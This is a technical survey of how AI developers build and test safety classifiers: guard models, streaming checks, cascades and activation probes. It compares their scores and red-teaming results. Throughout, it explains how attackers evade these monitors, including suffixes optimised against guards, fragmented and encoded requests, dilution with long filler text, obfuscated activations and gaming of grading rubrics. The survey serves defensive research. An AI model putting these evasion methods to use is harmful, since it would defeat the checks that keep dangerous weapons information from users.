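### Models that apply any written policy

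A fixed list of categories suits a general chatbot, but a games company may want to allow violence and a bank may want to block investment advice. Such changes usually require new labels and more training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this by taking the policy as part of its input. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight versions, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Developers supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds, according to the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. The model reasons in text about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict.

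A developer can therefore change a rule by editing a document. Some developers may not need to write their own, because OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. *UniGuard* (2026) lists PolicyGuard and DynaGuard as other guard models trained to detect violations of a given policy.

The simplest alternative, which requires no training, is to give a general model the policy and ask it to act as a judge. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested this approach with gpt-5-thinking, a leading model at the time, and with the ordinary gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard. The table also includes the Qwen Team's results for guard models with fixed lists on the same two benchmarks.

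| Model | ToxicChat, F1 | OpenAI moderation set, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), loose mode | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| gpt-5-thinking as judge | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53.8 | 79.5 |

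The two developers tested their own models under different conditions, so differences of a few points between their scores mean little. OpenAI also had an advantage on the moderation set, which it had released, because it could give its models its own internal policies. A guard model with a fixed list of categories has to use its built-in policy on every test set, regardless of who labeled it.

A harder internal test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right label under all of them. A model that was 95% accurate on each of ten policies would pass about 60% of the time if its errors were independent. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner had the highest pass rate, at 52.2%. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard reached 46.3%, slightly above the 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a still larger general model. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b reached 32.5%, so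 training a model to apply policies helped considerably.

OpenAI nevertheless found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for complex risks. Reasoning about every message also takes time and computation, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes sends the user the answer before the Safety Reasoner has finished.

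A guard model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions from an attacker. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message was designed to make the model write a phrase that its system message had forbidden. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. The test measured the models as chatbots, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could change a guard model's verdict.

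### Small detectors of prompt injection

Prompt injection detectors look for signs of an attack, mostly regardless of what the text is about. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small encoder, with 86 million weights in its larger version, that classifies text as an attack or not. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, tested it on ordinary harmful requests, which contain no attack technique. It flagged 48% of the requests in the AdvBench benchmark and 9% of those in StrongReject, with almost no false alarms on four sets of harmless prompts. As a general content filter, it would miss most harmful requests, and WildGuard, which flagged at least 99% of the requests in both benchmarks, would be a better choice.

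False alarms are a particular danger for these detectors because harmless documents are full of instructions. A colleague's email might ask the reader to ignore the previous message, and a detector that has learned to react to the word "ignore" would flag it. To address this, PIGuard, another small encoder, was trained on harmless examples generated from the words that set off false alarms. Both detectors need little enough compute to run on every web page and email an agent reads, but Nasr and colleagues got past both with adaptive attacks.

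### Prompts, finished responses and streams

A check on the prompt runs before the primary model starts, so it has to predict the answer. The primary model may refuse a harmful request, or give a dangerous answer to one that looks harmless. The Qwen Team found that labels differ more between benchmarks for prompts than for responses. It suggests that this is because some benchmark designers would allow a borderline prompt and rely on the primary model to answer safely, while others would block it.

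A guard model that checks the finished response can use the answer itself as evidence. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports how much seeing the response helps classifiers predict whether an exchange turned out harmful. The metric is the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every threshold and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. WildGuard scored 0.041 from the prompt alone and 0.615 with the response. Llama Guard 3 improved from 0.037 to 0.252, and reached 0.885 after fine-tuning on the study's own labels. After fine-tuning, four classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 from the prompt alone. The study did not include a classifier trained only on prompts, which might have scored higher.

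If a guard model checks a response only once it is finished, the system must either delay the answer or let the user read it before the check. A harmful response can also look harmless when its meaning depends on a code that the user set up in the prompt, so the guard model needs both the prompt and the response as input.

A streaming guard model checks the response while the primary model is still writing it. A developer can do this with an ordinary guard model by resubmitting the text so far after every 32 tokens, but the guard model then processes about 160,000 tokens for a 3,200-token answer. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this repetition by keeping its earlier computations and classifying each new token as it arrives.

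Training such a model requires a label for every token, and people find it hard to agree on the exact token at which a response becomes harmful. The Qwen Team generated these labels automatically. For each opening portion of a harmful response, several language models wrote possible continuations, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard classified the results. If it rated at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, another model judged the opening without considering what might follow. The team set the boundary at the first token where both checks found the response harmful, and labeled every token after it harmful.

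Streaming guard models make a decision at every token. *NExT-Guard* (2026) explains that evaluators count a response as unsafe if the model raises an alarm at any point. If errors were independent, even a 0.001% chance of a false alarm at each token would give a 1,000-token response about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. Qwen3Guard raises an alarm only when two consecutive tokens look harmful, which prevents some false alarms caused by isolated errors.

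The streaming version's F1 scores are about two points lower than those of the version that sees the whole response. In 86% of 813 test responses, the first token it flagged was in the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one. In about 67% of 569 responses that also included the primary model's reasoning, it detected the harm within the first 128 tokens. The user may already have read any text that came before the flagged token. A streaming check also can't anticipate harm that becomes clear only later, such as when the last step turns a list of ordinary chemicals into a recipe.

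### New harms and unfamiliar wording

Guard models often do worse on attacks that don't resemble public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of them framed as business or research questions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, WildGuard's from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Llama Guard 3's from 51.1% to 24.8%.

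Part of this fall may come from the test's design. Young labelled 135 of the 145 new prompts harmful, while the public set contained hundreds of harmless messages that most guard models classified correctly. Some of the new prompts also look harmless. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a company might well want its assistant to answer. Some of the guard models' apparent errors may therefore reflect differences in policy about what counts as harmful. The comparison is still a good reason to test a guard model on unpublished examples.

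Young also found two guard models that sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron did so in 13.6% of cases and one of IBM's Granite Guardian models in 11.1%. The surrounding software needs a rule for cases where the guard model returns no classification. If it treats them as safe, an attacker can bypass the guard model by causing it to fail in this way. If it blocks them, more harmless prompts are refused.

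### Other languages

The Qwen Team tested WildGuard on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, and measured an F1 score of 93.9 in English, 17.3 in Arabic, and 37.5 on average across 30 less widely covered languages. The largest Qwen3Guard model's score dropped much less in strict mode, from 92.1 in English to an average of 83.9 across those 30 languages. In loose mode it dropped from 74.8 to 43.9, so a threshold that works in English can perform badly in other languages.

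The drop in scores outside English varies greatly between tests. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), WildGuard scored 82.2 in English, 78.0 in Arabic and 78.3 in the languages grouped as "others". Llama Guard 3 did better in Arabic than in English. A developer who serves users in many languages can't rely on a single multilingual average.

### Long conversations

Most training examples for guard models are short. Chen and colleagues placed labelled passages in harmless text from Wikipedia to make inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. Across 15 guard models and modes, the share of harmful inputs detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points.

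| Guard model | Detected at 250 words | At 4,000 words | At 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion weights) | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), strict mode | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fell the least. Reasoning before the verdict can't fully explain this, because a guard model from Nvidia that also reasons first fell from 77% to 15%.

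Most of the loss in detection comes from harmless text diluting the harmful passage. When Chen and colleagues filled the input with copies of the harmful passage instead of harmless text, average detection fell only from 85% to 68%. With harmless filler, the guard models gave less and less attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its input) to the harmful passage. The samples are artificial, but filler from real chatbot conversations had a similar effect, cutting average detection across six guard models from 69% to 27%.

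The most effective remedy was to split the text into segments of 64 to 512 words, classify each one separately and block the input if any segment is flagged. A version that adjusts the segment size to the length of the text raised the average F1 score of the six guard models from 65 to 82. It requires more computation, and an attacker could still spread a request across segments so that none looks harmful alone.

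### LADE and attacks aimed at each guard

An attacker who knows which guard model a system uses can optimise the prompt against it. Lee and colleagues tested several guard models in this way, along with a detector of their own called LADE, which needs no separate model. Before the primary model writes the first token of its answer, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. LADE reads these probabilities for 500 tokens, chosen because their averages differ most between harmful and harmless requests. It then measures how far the resulting list of numbers, **x**(*q*), lies from the five nearest lists in a stored collection from known harmful requests:

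$$d(q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \lVert \mathbf{x}(q) - \mathbf{x}_j \rVert$$

The system blocks the request if *d*(*q*) is at or below a threshold, because it then resembles the known harmful ones.

The attack extended GCG, the automated search for a suffix that makes a model comply, by also trying to lower the guard model's harm score or, against LADE, to increase the distance. The attacker had full access to every component and attacked each detector using 50 harmful prompts and the same search budget. Llama 3 8B was the primary model.

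| Detector | Detected under ordinary GCG | Detected under the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61% | 0 of 50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92% | 0 of 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 1 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 11 of 50 |
| LADE | 100% | 24 of 50 |

Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's lead to its use of the primary model's own probabilities. To get past LADE, an attacker has to change those probabilities while still making the same model comply. If the guard is a separate model, the attacker can work more independently on evading the guard and on making the primary model comply.

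The test used only 50 prompts, so by the usual margin of error, LADE's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%, and WildGuard's from about 13% to 35%. The results under ordinary GCG seem to come from a larger set, since 61.3% of 50 is not a whole number, so the table doesn't compare exactly the same prompts before and after. The table also shows only whether each detector flagged the prompt, not whether the primary model then gave a harmful answer.

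LADE's designers also ran the test, and a further attack reduced its detection rate to 24%. Adding examples of successful evasions to its stored collection raised the rate to 48%, but in a separate test the same change increased false alarms from 2.2% to 5.4%. LADE's false alarms also depend on the primary model. It flagged 1% of 100 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects with Llama 3 and 28% with Mistral 7B.

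## Classifier cascades and activation probes

LADE reads the primary model's next-token probabilities. An activation probe reads the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token before the model produces those probabilities. The model computes activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. A developer can therefore run one on all traffic and send only suspicious cases to a guard model that reads the text. Anthropic arrived at this arrangement, called a cascade, in stages, starting in 2025 with two guard models that read only text.

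### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers consisted of one guard model for prompts and another for responses. Anthropic trained both on synthetic data based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons example, acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden, while explaining high-school chemistry is permitted. They found that including permitted topics was essential to prevent excessive refusals.

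A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover the rules, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and they also have a model invent new attacks. They then add harmless texts from contractors to the training set. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new data.

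The response classifier has to judge text that is still unfinished, but each training label covers a whole response. Its loss therefore adds up a prediction at every token:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the whole response is harmful and 0 if not, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate, after *t* of the *T* tokens, of the probability that the whole response will be harmful. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is small when *p*ₜ is close to *y*. *L*NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which limits overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

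During training, the estimate mixes the classifier's score at the current token, *z*ₜ, with its highest score so far:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{k\le t}\sigma(z_k)$$

The function σ turns a score into a probability. Using the maximum matches deployment, where the system can't reverse a decision to stop a response. But training on the maximum alone can be unstable, since only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights. The developers start with ω at 0 and raise it to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

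Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers for chemical weapons content on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The cost and refusal figures apply only to the chemical weapons classifiers, though they are often quoted for the whole system. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, similar classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

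In a separate test on prompts written by human red-teamers, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with refusal training alone. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the response classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

### Judging a response together with its prompt

The response classifier did not receive the prompt as input, so it could miss a harmful answer written in a code that the user had set up in the prompt. More training cannot fix this, because the evidence is in the prompt. The 2025 system relied on the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

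Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get around classifiers that check the prompt and the response separately. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters fragments of a harmful request through harmless material so that the prompt classifier does not flag it, and the primary model reassembles the request. An output obfuscation attack disguises the response, sometimes making it impossible to interpret without the prompt. Attackers can combine the two methods.

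Disguises of this kind also make the primary model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores 25%. One attack that combined fragments with disguised output reduced its accuracy to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. A model with 32.3% accuracy is of little use to an attacker who needs reliable chemistry. But the smaller drop under the second attack suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

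Anthropic's answer was the exchange classifier, a guard model that judges a response together with the prompt that produced it. It estimates

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x,\, y_{1:t}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad p(\text{harmful} \mid y_{1:t})$$

where *x* is the prompt and *y*₁:ₜ is the response so far. It checks the prompt alone, then checks the growing response in batches of tokens while keeping its earlier computations. This also helps against reconstruction attacks. The fragments may look harmless in the prompt, but once the model starts to reassemble them, the text often resembles the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

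Cunningham and colleagues gave their existing prompt classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, the whole exchange instead of only the prompt. This needed no new training method. Red-teamers then found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query. The safeguards used 50% more compute because a Haiku-sized model now processed every response instead of a smaller one.

### What a cascade saves

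A cascade brings the cost down by using the expensive classifier rarely. If the cheap classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to the expensive one, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Anthropic's first cascade used two exchange classifiers. The cheap one cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed about 10% of traffic to it, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Only part of that saving came from the cascade, because a newer model and more efficient software also cut the cost of the expensive classifier to a third.

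The first classifier, which uses less compute than the second, can raise many false alarms without annoying users. If it wrongly flags a student's chemistry question, the second classifier checks the question and lets it through. The second classifier can't correct a miss, because it never receives exchanges that the first one passes. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from its own red-teaming.

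About 77% of this cascade's compute went to the lightweight first-stage classifier, because it processed every input. Replacing it with something that uses almost no compute would leave little beyond the compute used for escalated cases.

### A linear probe at every token

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the token at position *t*, the score is

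$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

where ψₜ is the list of activations for that token, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Anthropic's probe uses the activations of every layer, joined into one long list. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the compute used by a probe and by a separate guard model, using two of Google's open models as examples. By their count, Gemma 3 27B has 46 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A probe on all of them does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model based on Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion weights, needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

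A probe that acted on each token separately would cause many false alarms, since one odd token could stop a response. The training program therefore averages the scores over a window of *M* = 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If one token scores +8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. The +8 token alone would have given more than 99.9%. Sixteen tokens that each score +2 average +2, or 88%, so sustained moderate scores still produce a high probability. In tests, both much shorter and much longer windows made the probe worse. The deployed system uses a running average in which older tokens count for progressively less, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

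The probe also has to learn from labels that cover whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, their labels are 1 and 0, so an ordinary loss pushes the probe to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm. A probe trained on many such pairs would score harmless openings too high and give less confident scores later in the exchange.

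Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a softmax-weighted loss, which gives more weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest:

$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The parameter τ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and Anthropic uses τ = 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has 90 positions that score −4, covering the harmless opening, and 10 that score +2. The opening makes up 90% of the positions but gets only about 2% of the weight, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring it as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula penalizes false alarms. If one position scores +2 and the other 99 score −4, that one position gets 80% of the weight. This suits a system in which a single alarm ends the response.

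The probe worked best with both the averaging and the weighted loss. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with two exchange classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. They set each of the three to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It beat the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, and none of the red-teamers had designed their attacks against it.

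This was better than Anthropic's earlier results had suggested. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the primary model.

Probes have two practical disadvantages that text classifiers don't. A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of one model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out, so an update to the primary model may leave the probe out of date. Probes also require access to the activations, so a company that builds on another company's model through an interface can't add one.

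### Combining the probe with a text classifier

The production system that Anthropic described in January 2026 runs a linear probe on every exchange. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives +1 and the classifier −4, the final score is −1.25, because the classifier's score outweighs the probe's weak sign of harm. If the probe gives +4 and the classifier −1, the final score is +1.75. The probe therefore contributes to the final score as well as filtering which exchanges reach the classifier.

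The probe adds almost no compute, so the average is about 5.5% of what it would take to run the more compute-intensive classifier on everything. The earlier cascade used 43%, so this is roughly an eightfold reduction, which matches what Cunningham and colleagues report.

The combination also catches more attacks than either part. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier together did better than the two text classifiers together, even though a second text classifier takes far more compute to run than a probe. A second detector adds most when it misses different attacks from the first, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

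The likely reason is that the text classifiers resemble each other. Both are language models trained on the same data for the same task, and both take only the text as input. The probe was trained on similar data, but its input is the primary model's activations. To answer a disguised request, the primary model has to interpret it, and some trace of the meaning may remain in its activations even when a smaller guard model fails to decode the text. A text classifier, however, can draw on all of a language model's training, while the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the primary model's activations.

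The measured correlation supports this explanation but does not prove it. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it, which inflates the result. The effect is probably small, because equal weights worked almost as well.

### Red-teaming the four systems

Anthropic tested each system by offering rewards for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The maximum reward rose from $25,000 to $35,000 over the campaigns.

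To grade the answers, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question. Language models turned the key information into a rubric, a list of points that a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of the unprotected model's answer. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

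Grading rubrics are easy to exploit. In the 2025 programme, which used ten questions, the most successful participants mostly exploited the rubric rather than defeating the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points for their length. The scores may therefore overstate the danger of some vulnerabilities counted in these programmes.

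That programme also tested a prototype that was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the programme, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in enough detail. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme on the first-generation classifiers.

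The comparison of January 2026 covers systems with much lower refusal rates. Compute is relative to Anthropic's own version of the last-generation system.

| System | Compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
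| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The clearest result is the saving in compute. Anthropic estimates that the production system adds about 1% more compute when it protects Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on refusals is mixed. The production system's refusal rate was 0.05%, measured over a month in which it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking it. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the original 2025 tests. However, the rate is only about a third lower than that of the last-generation system in the table, and the two systems in between had lower refusal rates than the production system.

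The number of vulnerabilities is too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the conditions before testing the first cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their rubrics, and raised the rewards for universal attacks. These changes probably made the later tests harder for the defence, so the production system may be better than the raw comparison suggests.

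Four attacks got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. One attack did the same to the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme got all eight answers from either cascade. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme had missed these in 569,000 queries, so its failure to find one for the production system in 198,000 is weak evidence that none exists. Most participants were also attacking by hand, whereas the UK AI Security Institute has since used an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers.

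### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how they were developed on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes check users' inputs but not the model's outputs.

Their main problem was long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. If 100 tokens score +5 and the other 99,900 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as with no harmful passage. Chen and colleagues found a similar dilution in text guard models.

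Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids the dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to set off an alarm. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise. Their probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which produces a list of features *y*ⱼ. It then computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

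The learned list *v* turns a token's features into a score, and *q* sets how much weight the token gets within its window. By default, the probe has ten pairs of *q* and *v*.

The table compares this design with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompt as text and judged it.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
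|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe over the whole prompt | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Chosen probe, windows of ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe handled long prompts without being trained on them, which would have cost 22 times as much. It still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over two-fifths of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. These high miss rates are partly deliberate, because Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose their thresholds.

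Their cascade works differently from Anthropic's. It has two thresholds. The system allows a prompt that scores below the lower one, flags a prompt above the upper one, and asks a language model about those in between:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

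Here *s*(*x*) is the probe's score. The language model receives only the inputs on which the probe is uncertain, so it can't correct a confident false alarm, whereas Anthropic's exchange classifier checks everything that the probe flags. In return, Google's design avoids running the language model on obvious attacks. With errors weighted as above, a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

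Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. After trying about 2,500 designs, it produced one that performed about as well as the researchers' own.

### OpenAI's topic filter and newer activation classifiers

OpenAI used a cascade for biology in its ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier checks whether an exchange is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute judges whether the content is dangerous.

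Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a jailbreak, because the fast classifier doesn't have to judge what the user intends. To avoid it, an attacker has to hide the subject itself. However, harmless text on the same topic, such as biology homework, also goes on to the second classifier, which uses more compute. Anthropic's probe screens for harmful exchanges from the start, so it can pass most homework without a further check, but harmful exchanges are harder to recognise than topics.

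OpenAI has since adopted activation probes as well. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as the lowest layer of the system that monitors the company's own agents, below a model that reviews suspicious cases and an agent that investigates them. In November 2026 OpenAI also published a method for training activation classifiers. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compare that method with other developers' designs and with their own probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model.

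| Developer | Processing of each token | Combination of tokens | What one training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear score | Running average | One exchange |
| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Weighted averages in windows, then the highest | Whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Weighted average with decay | One turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Recurrent memory | One request, action or explanation |

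Reflection AI's probe reads activations from a single layer and has about 350,000 weights. At each token, it updates a recurrent memory, which is a short list of numbers, so its score can depend on something the user wrote much earlier.

Alfano and colleagues address the same problem as Anthropic's weighted loss, but by changing the labels. They had a language model divide each conversation into chunks and label each one, so that the probe could learn where the harm was instead of having to infer it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, compared with 0.64 for the same probe trained on one label per conversation. The single label was slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947. Chunk labels are therefore worth the extra work mainly if the developer wants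 to stop one harmful step and let the rest of the conversation continue.

Alfano and colleagues also compared their probe with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that read the same conversations as text. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe detected 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%, so much of the probe's advantage was in locating the harm within a conversation.

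Text models did better than the probe on other tests. On isolated cybersecurity questions, Kimi K3 and two other text models were more accurate at low false positive rates. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe wrongly flagged 0.56% and the text models at most 0.09%, though the text models judged whole sessions while the probe judged every token. The probe was specialised for long agent conversations about cyberattacks, whereas the text models were general models given a written policy.

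Reflection AI's measurements also show that running a probe slows responses somewhat. When the probe shared the four chips that ran the primary model, 64 simultaneous users received 4.8% less text per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the loss in text per second to 0.6%, but required a fifth chip. The probe adds negligible computation, as Cunningham and colleagues calculated, but the system still has to hold back each token until its score arrives.

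### Attackers who optimise against a probe

Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool than a text classifier, because an attacker controls the model's input but can't easily control its internal representations. The argument is plausible for an attacker who can only type into a chat window, but it doesn't hold for one who can optimise against the activations directly.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) tested a wide range of monitors that read activations and found none robust. An attacker could make the activations resemble those of harmless text while the model still behaved harmfully. Attacks that avoided a simple detector of unusual activations often fooled probes too, even though they weren't designed to. This contradicts the idea that a harmful answer must leave a detectable trace in the activations. Reading several layers helped, and Anthropic's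 probe reads every layer, but nobody has shown that this is enough.

Such attacks are easiest with the model's weights, which users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT don't have. An attacker without the weights also can't tell which part of a cascade caused a block. The protection is weaker for an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the model can leave the probe out.

There is little evidence from attackers who don't have the weights. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. To produce their stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request only once, without feedback from the probe, and the chosen probe still missed 42.5% of them.

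Alfano and colleagues report a much better figure. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against Beam, and the probe would have left only 0.56% undetected. But the attacker had adapted to Beam, not to the probe, which they tested afterwards on a fixed list of recorded attacks. The result also looks worse when counted by goal instead of by attempt. Before monitoring, the attacker had achieved 77 of 88 harmful goals at least once, and for 16 of those 77, the probe would have missed at least one successful attack. A criminal needs only one of those attacks, and could look for more with the probe switched on.

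## Monitoring agents' actions and accounts over time

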